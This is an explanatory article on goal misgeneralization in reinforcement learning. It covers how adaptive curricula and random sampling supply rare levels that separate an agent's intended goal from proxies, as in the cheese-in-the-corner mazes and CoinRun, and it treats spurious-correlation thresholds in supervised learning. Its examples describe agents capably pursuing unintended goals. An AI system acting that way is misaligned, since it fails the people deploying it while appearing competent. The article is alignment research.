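# Adaptive curricula and unsupervised environment design as a source of goal-disambiguating episodes

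## What a goal-disambiguating episode is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers can seldom train an agent in every situation it will later meet, so they train it in a varied sample and rely on it to generalize. One way this can fail is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays capable in a new situation but acts as if pursuing a goal its designer never intended. The risk arises when an unintended goal would have earned the same reward in almost all of training, because training then does little to favour the intended one.

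Only episodes in which the two goals require different behaviour can correct the mistake, and they may be very rare. How rare they are depends on how the designer picks training environments. The simplest method draws them at random. Unsupervised environment design (UED) instead chooses or constructs them automatically to suit the agent's current behaviour. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced UED to spare developers from specifying every awkward case by hand, and to train agents that cope better with unfamiliar environments. Researchers later asked whether UED also keeps providing episodes that can correct the agent's goal.

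### The mouse and the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the task with the cheese usually in the upper left corner and kept it simple enough for a program to calculate the best possible score in any maze.

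Their maze is a grid of 13 by 13 cells, about a quarter of them walls. A mouse starts in some open cell and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. If it has not found the cheese after 128 steps, the episode ends with no reward.

A *level* is one fully specified training environment, here a maze with fixed walls, starting cell and cheese cell. The word comes from video games, but *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) points out that it fits many other problems. For a robot arm that stacks blocks, a level is one initial arrangement of the blocks and arm and one target formation. A *level distribution* gives the probability of drawing each level.

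The mouse's *policy* is its rule for choosing moves given what it observes. It observes the whole maze, so a mouse that walks past the cheese can see the cheese. The *return* is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so reaching the cheese on step *d* adds 0.999^(*d* − 1) to the return, or about 0.989 for a 12-step walk. If the shortest route has *d* steps, no policy can get a return above 0.999^(*d* − 1), and if walls cut the cheese off completely, every policy gets zero.

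### The wrong goal, pursued competently

The *true goal* is the reward function that the designer intends and trains with, which here gives 1 for reaching the cheese. A *proxy goal* is a different reward function that calls for nearly the same behaviour in most training levels, such as one that gives 1 the first time the mouse steps into the top-left corner. Nobody trains the mouse on the proxy goal. It matters only because a mouse that heads for the corner gets full reward whenever the cheese is there. The training algorithm uses only the reward, so it then reinforces this habit just as it would reinforce cheese-seeking.

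A mouse can also fail to reach the cheese because it is bad at mazes, which is less dangerous than competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of competence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner around every obstacle and accumulated more negative reward than it would have by acting at random.

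Definitions differ on how much competence to require. Langosco and colleagues require that the policy get low reward while its behaviour looks more like goal pursuit than like an arbitrary mechanism. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must also be capable of the intended goal, meaning that it could achieve it after a little further tuning. Neither definition requires an inner desire or a stored representation of the goal. For the mouse, Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that policies failing in the unusual mazes still did well in the ordinary ones, and that they scored highly by the proxy goal in the unusual ones. That meets Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues' would also require evidence that the same mouse quickly becomes good at finding the cheese when retrained.

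*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the best evidence that an agent's "goal" can be more than a loose description of erratic behaviour. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered each agent pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. If an agent has something like a goal, a single score for each object should predict its choices. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others, although training had not constrained those choices. Both this experiment and the mouse example use toy mazes.

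Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly written reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" for cases where the goal that developers or users supply imperfectly represents what they want. In the mouse example, the reward is correct in every maze, and the problem comes from which mazes the mouse has seen.

### Sorting levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this to classify levels. A policy is proxy-optimal in a level if no other policy scores higher on the proxy goal in that level.

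- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some proxy-optimal policy falls more than *C* short of the best achievable return for the true goal, where *C* is a constant of zero or more.

The latter is usually shortened to "distinguishing level", and a goal-disambiguating episode is an episode played in one. When *C* is zero, every level belongs to exactly one class. When *C* is larger, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy in them reduces the return on the true goal, but never by more than *C*.

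Three mazes illustrate the definitions. They have the same walls and the same starting cell, which is 12 steps from the top-left corner by the shortest route, and differ only in where the cheese is.

When the cheese is in the corner, the quickest way to the corner is also the quickest way to the cheese. Every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is optimal for the true goal, so the level is non-distinguishing.

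When the cheese is on the far side, 15 steps from the start and in a different direction from the corner, the level is distinguishing. A mouse can play optimally for the proxy goal by walking straight to the corner and staying there until time runs out, but its true return is then zero, when it could have been about 0.986.

A level with the *cheese in a sealed pocket*, well away from the corner, is non-distinguishing. At a glance it resembles the far-side level, but no policy can reach the cheese, so every policy, including the corner-seekers, gets a true return of zero and is optimal.

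The pocket level shows why the definition treats the two goals asymmetrically. In that level, every policy does equally well on the true goal, while walking directly to the corner does best on the proxy goal. A symmetric definition would therefore count the level as disambiguating. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a symmetric condition, under which training is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. This suits the paper's proof that ambiguous training may produce an agent with the wrong goal as long as the training procedure has no preference among agents that perform optimally. Under that condition, training in the pocket level alone would be unambiguous, yet it could never teach the mouse to give up the corner, because the reward is zero whatever the mouse does.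 The asymmetric definition is better for counting useful training levels because it picks out exactly those that can penalize pursuing the proxy goal at the true goal's expense.

The full term in Abdel Sadek and colleagues is "*possibly* proxy *C*-distinguishing". The qualifier matters because the definition requires only that one bad proxy-optimal policy exists, and the mouse in training may not follow that policy. The proxy goal gives a single reward for reaching the corner, and nothing the mouse does afterwards changes it. In the far-side level, one proxy-optimal mouse therefore stays in the corner, while another touches the corner and then goes on to the cheese. In an extreme case, walls seal off the corner but not the cheese. Every policy is then proxy-optimal, from walking straight to the cheese to never moving, and the level still counts as distinguishing.

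### Regret

*Regret* puts a number on the loss. It is the best return achievable in a level minus the return that the current policy gets there:

regret(policy, level) = best achievable return in the level − return of the policy in the level

A mouse that walks to the corner and stays there has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner, because its return of 0.989 is the best achievable. When the cheese is on the far side, the mouse gets a return of zero where 0.986 was achievable, so its regret is 0.986.

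Now take the mouse that touches the corner first and then fetches the cheese. Suppose the far side is 21 steps from the corner. The whole trip takes 33 steps and earns about 0.968, for a regret of 0.018. Both mice are proxy-optimal in the same distinguishing level, but the first mouse has over fifty times the regret of the second, because the discount is so mild that a detour barely reduces the return. A distinguishing level therefore puts strong pressure on a mouse that abandons the cheese and very little on one that visits the corner on the way.

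The constant *C*, by contrast, hardly matters in this maze. No shortest route in a grid of this size is longer than 128 steps, so reaching the cheese by the shortest route always gives a return of at least 0.88, while a mouse that stays in the corner gets none of that return. Any *C* below 0.88 therefore gives the same classification. Classification is less clear-cut in some other environments, such as Keys and Chests, also from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where the mouse collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. A mouse that overvalues keys loses a little return on each unnecessary detour, and how much it loses depends on the layout. The researchers therefore use an approximate rule that counts levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as non-distinguishing and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as distinguishing.

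A level can have high regret without being distinguishing, and vice versa. A mouse early in training that wanders around a maze with the cheese in the corner has high regret, even though the level is non-distinguishing. A mouse that has properly learned to seek cheese has no regret, even in a distinguishing level. Regret depends on the current policy and reflects failures of every kind. It is useful because designers usually don't know the proxy goal, and they can compute regret without it.

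### Base share and training share

The *base share*, α, is the fraction of distinguishing levels in the distribution from which levels are first drawn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues control it by mixing levels from two maze generators. One always puts the cheese in the corner, and the other, which supplies a proportion α of the levels, puts it in a random open cell. They tried values of α from one in 100,000 to one in ten, plus zero and one for comparison. It is worrying when the base share is close to zero in training but most levels the agent meets afterward are distinguishing.

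Their training settings illustrate how rare that is. A run in this maze lasts 200 million steps, with 256 levels per batch and 128 steps per level. If every batch is drawn afresh at random, the mouse goes through about 1.6 million levels. If one level in 100 is distinguishing, each batch contains two or three of them. If one in 100,000 is, the entire run contains about 16.

The *training share* is the fraction of distinguishing levels among those the agent trains on, after any selection or generation. Under domain randomization, where levels are drawn from a fixed random distribution, it equals the base share apart from chance variation. A method that selects or builds levels can raise the training share far above the base share, or lower it by favouring non-distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot training share against base share, and the distance above the diagonal shows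 how much a method has amplified the rare distinguishing levels, which UED must do to work as a remedy.

Both figures are slightly too high in the experiments because the experiments count a maze as distinguishing whenever the cheese is away from the corner, including mazes where the cheese is walled off, which teach the agent nothing. The overestimate is smaller for the training share under UED, because the UED methods tested soon discard mazes with unreachable cheese.

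### Two assumptions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two assumptions that every method of this kind depends on. The first is that the designer can train in distinguishing levels once something has found them. Such levels have to be available, as they are in a simulator where the cheese can go in any open cell, but nobody needs to know the proxy goal in advance or recognize a distinguishing level on sight. If every level within reach before deployment is non-distinguishing, these methods have nothing to amplify, and another remedy is needed, such as an agent that notices it is somewhere unfamiliar and asks an expert for help.

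The other assumption is that the reward is correct in those levels. This is trivial for the mouse, since the program only has to check whether mouse and cheese share a cell. Elsewhere, this assumption is less likely to hold than the first. Designers write and test reward functions with ordinary cases in mind, and in the situation that matters most here, distinguishing levels are rare. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. The assumption fails there because the snippets that would separate "correct" from "what the engineer would call correct" are the ones the engineer gets wrong.

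## Random sampling with a fixed share of distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare adaptive methods with a domain randomization baseline, which draws levels from one fixed distribution. The agent sees a wide variety of levels, but how often it meets a distinguishing level depends entirely on that distribution, which is chosen before training.

### Origins in robotics

Training in a simulator is cheaper and safer than training a physical robot, but simulators get lighting, friction and other details wrong, so what a robot learns there may not work in reality. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make the simulator so varied that reality would fall within its range. They trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image they randomized the textures,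 the lights and the camera position, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. The images looked nothing like photographs, yet the network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, with no training on images of the real table. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces this approach to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 to randomize completely every aspect of a simulator that has no basis in reality, and to randomize the rest slightly.

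Tobin and colleagues used supervised learning, without rewards, but their use of random textures is relevant to proxy goals. They gave every object a random texture in every image, so the network could not use colour to identify the object it had to find, only size and shape. Fully randomizing a feature removes it as a possible proxy, provided the designer thinks to randomize it. The problem in the mouse example is that the position of the cheese hardly varies.

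### Why the training share stays put

In reinforcement learning, domain randomization repeats a short loop. With the settings that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, it goes as follows:

1. Draw 256 new levels from the fixed distribution.
2. Run the current policy for 128 steps in each level and record what happens.
3. Update the policy on those 32,768 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes moves more likely if they turned out better than expected, while limiting how far one update can change the policy.
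4. Discard the levels and start again.

A run of 200 million steps repeats this loop about 6,100 times. The loop's first step doesn't depend on the policy, so a mouse that fails in every distinguishing level is no more likely to get one than a mouse that has mastered them all. Over a full run, the training share differs from α only by chance, typically by about a hundredth of a percentage point at α = 1%.

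The share of distinguishing levels in a single batch can differ from α. At α = 1%, about one batch in 13 contains no distinguishing level, and at 0.1% about three-quarters of batches contain none. An update on such a batch reinforces walking to the corner just as much as walking to the cheese.

### Why a corner-seeker can count as nearly optimal

Standard reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return over the training distribution. Real training stops somewhat short of that, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent with a tolerance, ε. A policy is approximately optimal if its average return is within ε of the best possible. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and write β for the share of distinguishing levels after deployment, which is larger than α. Their Theorem 1 then states:

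*If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that is within ε of the best average return in training, but that in deployment is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than βC short of the best average return on the true goal.*

The proof constructs such a policy level by level, which is possible because a policy observes the level and can behave differently in each one. In each *C*-distinguishing level, the policy follows a proxy-optimal behaviour that falls more than *C* short on the true goal, which exists by the definition of a distinguishing level. In every other level, it can follow any proxy-optimal behaviour.

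In training, this policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, where whatever is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, because all returns lie between 0 and 1. Therefore:

training shortfall ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε

In deployment the policy again loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, but it loses more than *C* in each of the others:

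deployment shortfall > (1 − β) × 0 + β × *C* = β*C*

Suppose α is 0.02, ε is 0.05 and, for simplicity, the best achievable return is 0.98 in every maze. A perfect cheese-seeker averages 0.98 in training. A mouse that always walks to the corner and stays there gets 0.98 in 98% of mazes and zero in the rest, for an average of 0.9604. Its shortfall of 0.0196 is less than half the tolerance ε, so it would count as nearly optimal even if it also navigated slightly worse. If 90% of mazes after deployment are distinguishing, the same mouse averages only 0.098, which is 0.882 below the best.

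The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. The cheese-seeker is also within the tolerance, and scores higher. Which of the two a training run produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and learning algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the theorem. The theorem also gives no safe value of α, because ε stands for how far from optimal a run happens to end, and a designer cannot look that up.

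The condition α ≤ ε assumes the worst case, in which pursuing the proxy loses all the reward in a distinguishing level. Often it loses less, so α can exceed ε while a proxy-seeking policy stays within tolerance. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, placed the coin at random and tested a policy that only moves or jumps to the right. It hit the coin in 55.5% of levels. If a proxy-seeking policy loses only about 0.45 per distinguishing level, it stays within a tolerance of 0.05 until α reaches roughly 11%.

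A policy can also pursue the wrong goal only some of the time. With α at 0.1 and ε at 0.05, a mouse that ignores the cheese in half of the distinguishing mazes is still approximately optimal. Raising α above the tolerance ε rules out a mouse that gets no reward in any distinguishing maze, but raising it further only gradually reduces how many kinds of maze the mouse can get wrong.

### Early experiments with coins and cheese

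Langosco and colleagues measured the effect of α in CoinRun. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with different layouts but with the coin always at the far right, so no level distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end. The agents learned to run to the right-hand end. They then trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the levels. They tested every agent on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often it reached the end without the coin.

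Randomizing the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced such failures, and larger shares reduced them further. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, adamShimi put the reduction at 2% at about two-thirds. He also pointed out that agents died or got stuck more often as the coin became more random, so the extra variety made them somewhat less competent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described the 2% share as preventing goal misgeneralization. That slightly overstates the result, since the failure rate kept falling at higher shares. They also note that nobody had tried a smaller nonzero share, so the experiment did not establish how small a share would be enough.

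Two percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels. If the hit rate that Armstrong and colleagues measured also applies here, a policy that just runs right would miss the coin in only about 900 of them, though the agent would return to each level many times over 200 million steps.

These accidental hits also complicate the measurement, because an agent that ignores the coin still scores well above zero. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the end, and it got 59.1% of randomly placed coins, less than four percentage points more than the trivial policy. They attribute the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, and they observed it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah and colleagues checked more directly by making the coin invisible, which barely changed the reward of an agent trained in the standard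 way.

Shah and colleagues also varied where the training coins could appear. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. They call this mild diversity, which describes the range of positions but not how often the coin was away from the end. They drew positions in steps of a tenth of the level's length, so coins could appear 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, and about two-thirds of them were away from the end. The experiment therefore shows that a narrow range of positions can be enough when distinguishing levels are common, but it does not test a low share of such levels.

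Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze, made the region larger from one agent to the next, and tested each agent with cheese anywhere in the maze. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though distinguishing levels were plentiful. With a region of just two cells, half of the training mazes already have the cheese outside the corner.

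A likely reason is that enlarging the region replaces one proxy goal with another. The agent no longer earns full reward by going to the corner cell, but it does by going to the corner area and taking whatever cheese is there. That habit loses reward only in training mazes where the cheese is outside the region. A base share is relative to a particular proxy goal, so the same distribution can have a share of one-half for one proxy and zero for another.

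In a related test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues limited the rare off-corner cheese to a square around the corner. Mice trained with domain randomization then did badly on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, whatever the size of the square. It is unclear why a narrow range was enough in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and gave their agent a memory, so the game may not be the only reason for the different results.

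### Three gridworlds and two level generators

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt three of Langosco and colleagues' tasks as small grids to test much lower shares. All three use the same maze size, wall density and time limit as the mouse example.

| Environment | Reward | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random open cell | 200 million |
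| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish placed independently | 200 million |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, at one key each | Collecting keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 400 million |

In Cheese on a Dish, touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first misses the cheese when the two are apart. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse can visit the corner first and still get the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level, because one kind has only three keys and the other has only three chests, so the maximum return is just under 3. When there are three keys, overvaluing them reduces the return only slightly, because the mouse needs them all anyway.

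Each environment mixes ordinary and distinguishing levels from two generators, as in the mouse example, with α again ranging from 0.00001 to 0.1. The researchers evaluated each trained mouse on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator, so almost all of the test levels separate the two goals. Some mazes are unsolvable because walls cut off the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, this affects about 18% of ordinary mazes and 7% of distinguishing ones, because it takes fewer walls to seal off a corner than an interior cell. At a nominal α of 10%, therefore, only about 9% of training mazes are both distinguishing and solvable. Because some test mazes are also unsolvable, even a perfect mouse would average below 1, so the realistic ceiling is the score of mice trained at α = 1.

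The mouse observes the maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids, called channels. One channel marks the walls, another the mouse's position, and others the objects. The policy is a neural network designed for images, with no memory of earlier steps. Domain randomization and the adaptive methods all train this network with PPO, using the same number of steps for policy updates. The adaptive methods use additional steps to evaluate candidate levels, so the comparison does not equalize total computation. These steps roughly double the running time, from about 40 to 80 minutes in the two cheese environments.

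### How many distinguishing levels random sampling needs

With domain randomization, the mouse misgeneralizes in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of training levels are distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, it generalizes correctly once about 1% are. Below these shares, its return on distinguishing levels drops, but it remains competent at mazes.

The higher of these thresholds is large in absolute terms. At α = 1% in Cheese in the Corner, the mouse trains in about 15,600 distinguishing mazes over the run, nearly all of them solvable, and still learns to go to the corner. The adaptive methods prevented this at the same base share by replaying or editing levels. These results do not contradict the 2% result in CoinRun, a different game with a different measure of failure, where failures became much rarer but did not disappear.

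The thresholds also show that ε depends on more than the learning algorithm. The two cheese environments use the same algorithm and number of steps, but their thresholds differ by a factor of about ten, probably because one proxy is easier to learn than the other. jbkjr and Langosco suggest that agents favour going to a fixed place because it requires only a simple pattern of movement. The corner is always in the same place, but the dish moves from maze to maze, so a mouse pursuing the dish has to locate an object, just as one pursuing the cheese does.

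The change around a threshold is gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one mouse from each Cheese in the Corner training setting in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting cell, moving only the cheese. As α increased, the mice reached the cheese in more positions, but some had blind spots, parts of the maze where they failed despite succeeding elsewhere. The tolerance in Theorem 1 permits this kind of partial failure. An average return can hide it, since a mouse with a few blind spots scores almost as well as one with none.

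### Longer training

A designer who cannot raise α can still give the mouse more distinguishing levels by training for longer. Theorem 1 gives some reason to expect this to work, because further training should bring the policy closer to optimal, which means a smaller ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1,500 million steps, with three runs per setting. At a share of 0.1%, the mouse gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower shares, the extra training had diminishing returns, and 1,500 million steps achieved less than most adaptive methods did in 200 million.

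The number of distinguishing levels in each run helps to explain this pattern:

| Base share | Training steps | Distinguishing levels in the run | Result in Cheese on a Dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | about 15,600 | Generalizes correctly |
| 0.1% | 200 million | about 1,600 | Misgeneralizes |
| 0.1% | 1,500 million | about 11,700 | Has largely stopped misgeneralizing |
| 0.01% | 1,500 million | about 1,200 | Still falls short of most adaptive methods |

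The two successful settings each supplied more than 10,000 distinguishing levels, while the two poor ones supplied fewer than 2,000. Even the longest run at 0.01% contained fewer distinguishing levels than the 200-million-step run at 0.1%, which also failed. The results are compatible with a requirement of several thousand distinguishing levels in this environment, whatever their share of the total. If that is the requirement, a share of 0.001% would take about 200 billion steps, a thousand times the original training length, to supply as many as the 1% run.

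Four settings are too few to establish such a rule, and it would not carry over to other environments. Training still went wrong in Cheese in the Corner with about 15,600 distinguishing levels. The researchers extended training only in Cheese on a Dish, where domain randomization was already most robust, so nobody has shown that longer training lowers the 10% thresholds. Researchers in supervised learning have measured thresholds for the minority fraction directly, which provides more evidence on how rare the corrective examples can be.

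### How the mouse sees the proxy

The 1% threshold in Cheese on a Dish depends heavily on how the mouse's observations represent the dish. Apart from the reward, the cheese and the dish play the same role in the maze. To make the dish more tempting, Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked its position in six identical channels and the cheese's position in only one. The extra channels add no information, but they make the dish a stronger signal for the network.

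When the researchers gave the dish one channel as well, domain randomization became fairly robust even at small values of α. Adding channels made it much more likely to fail. The adaptive methods were affected far less and still raised the training share by about as much as before. The threshold for random sampling can shift a lot even when the levels, the rewards and α stay the same. This is a problem for designers, who seldom know which features of real observations are redundant or easy to learn.

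The details of an image can matter in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of cases, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent saw a shrunken version of each image, and that the shrinking erased lines about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They rebuilt the task in a 5 by 5 maze with objects that remained visible, and trained over 1,000 agents.

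The preference for the yellow gem persisted, but it came largely from how computers store colour. An image consists of a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel alone. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. An agent's choice in that test explained about 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the channel an agent used accounts for much of the apparent preference for colour, but not all.

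None of these agents had trained in a level that separated colour from shape, so α was zero and the reward could not distinguish between the two goals. In a further set of 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Such rare outcomes would be easy to miss in the gridworld experiments, which used far fewer seeds, with only three for the longer training runs. Close to a threshold, the average result could be good even if an occasional mouse had learned the wrong goal.

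## Minority-fraction thresholds in supervised learning

Supervised learning trains a model on examples that each come with a label, the correct answer. The counterpart of a proxy goal in this setting is a *spurious correlation*, a link between the label and an irrelevant feature of the input that holds in most training examples. A model that relies on this spurious feature gets most training examples right, just as a mouse that walks to the corner usually gets the cheese. The *core feature* is the one that determines the label.

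The *minority* consists of the training examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, and the *minority fraction*, *m*, is their share of the training set. The remaining examples are the majority.

### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built what became a standard test case, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of images in each group:

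| Group | Type | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | Majority | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | Minority | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | Minority | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | Majority | 1,057 | 642 |

The minority has 240 of the 4,795 training images, so *m* is 5%. A model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but get every minority image wrong. Because average accuracy hides this failure, researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, describes it as the most common measure of robustness to spurious correlations.

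Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds. The network's average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it probably memorized some of them without learning to recognize waterbirds regardless of background.

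Changing the training while keeping the images the same lowered worst-group accuracy. It fell to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and to 6.7% with a single pass through the data instead of 300. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. The dataset alone therefore doesn't determine whether a 5% minority is enough.

All these figures come from ordinary training, which minimizes the average *loss*, a number that increases as the model's answers become more wrong or less certain. Methods such as group DRO and *Just Train Twice* (2021) give some examples extra weight, so the minority's effective fraction during training differs from its fraction in the dataset.

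### What happens as the fraction shrinks

Waterbirds has only one minority fraction, so it cannot reveal a threshold. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, varied the fraction in a simpler task. They divided images of handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and added an artificial feature that stood for background colour. The feature matched the class in anywhere from half to all of the training images, and in none of the test images. As the training correlation grew stronger, a linear classifier's test accuracy fell progressively. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) also found that worst-group accuracy drops under standard training as the correlation rises.

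*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) reports the nearest thing to an observed threshold. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In one of the main setups, the label is the product of ten of these values (the core feature), and the spurious feature is the product of four others. Changing any one value flips the product's sign, which makes long products much harder to learn than short ones. They trained a small network on a continuous supply of new examples and recorded how long it took to learn the core feature almost perfectly.

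Training time barely changed until the minority fraction fell to about 20%, meaning that the spurious feature agreed with the label in about 80% of examples. Below that fraction, training time rose steeply. With unlimited data, the network still eventually learned the core feature perfectly at every fraction tested, down to 1%.

Qiu and colleagues also derive how much a spurious feature slows learning down. Suppose the network has learned that feature first and trusts it exactly as much as it deserves, giving the label it indicates a probability of 1 − *m*. Its error is then *m* on each majority example and 1 − *m* on each minority example. Each example pushes the network towards the core feature in proportion to its error, so the average push is:

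(1 − *m*) × *m* + *m* × (1 − *m*) = 2*m*(1 − *m*)

Without a spurious correlation, an untrained network would give each label a probability of one-half, and the average push would also be one-half. The spurious feature therefore multiplies the push by 4*m*(1 − *m*). This factor is 0.64 at a minority fraction of 20%, 0.36 at 10%, 0.19 at 5% and 0.04 at 1%. The network initially learns the core feature about 1.6 times more slowly at 20% and 25 times more slowly at 1%. The slowdown grows smoothly, but so quickly at small fractions that a plot of training time can appear to have a threshold.

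*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a boundary for a two-layer network with *d* inputs. The label depends on the core feature, which is whether the first two inputs differ. The third input is a spurious feature that matches the label except in a minority fraction *m* of examples. If *m* shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows, accuracy on the minority tends to zero, even when training lasts long enough that the network would have learned the core feature without the spurious one.

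The result applies as *d* grows without limit, so it gives no critical percentage for a network of a particular size. It also does not settle what happens when *m* stays fixed. In simulations with 100 inputs, the network learned the core feature once *m* was large enough, but it also kept the spurious feature, with separate groups of neurons handling each.

### A linear classifier with a strong spurious feature

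A small example, based on a type of dataset that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed, shows how a sharp threshold can arise and why it moves. Each data point has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and a core feature equal to *y*. The spurious feature equals 10*y* in the majority and −10*y* in the minority, so it is ten times as strong as the core feature but sometimes wrong.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total. Let *c* be the core feature's contribution towards the correct label, and *s* the size of the spurious feature's contribution. The total in favour of the correct label is *c* + *s* in the majority and *c* − *s* in the minority, so the classifier gets the minority right only when *c* > *s*.

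Suppose it starts with both contributions at zero and trains by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With exponential loss, a common choice in theoretical work, the average loss is:

loss = (1 − *m*) e^(−(*c* + *s*)) + *m* e^(−(*c* − *s*))

Because the spurious feature is ten times as large, its contribution responds about a hundred times as fast: its weight changes ten times as much, and each change in the weight has ten times the effect. So *s* soon reaches the value that minimizes the loss for the current *c*, which is where the two groups pull on it equally:

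(1 − *m*) e^(−*s*) = *m* e^(*s*), so *s* = ½ ln((1 − *m*)/*m*)

This value doesn't depend on *c*, so *s* stays there while *c* keeps growing. Substituting it into the loss leaves 2√(*m*(1 − *m*)) e^(−*c*). Gradient descent on that gives *c* = ln(1 + 2√(*m*(1 − *m*)) *t*), where *t* is the number of steps times the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. Setting *c* equal to *s* gives the time at which the classifier starts to get the minority right:

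*t* = 1/(2*m*) − 1/(2√(*m*(1 − *m*)))

| Minority fraction | Spurious contribution *s* | Time until the minority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 1.47 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 2.30 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 3.45 | 484 |

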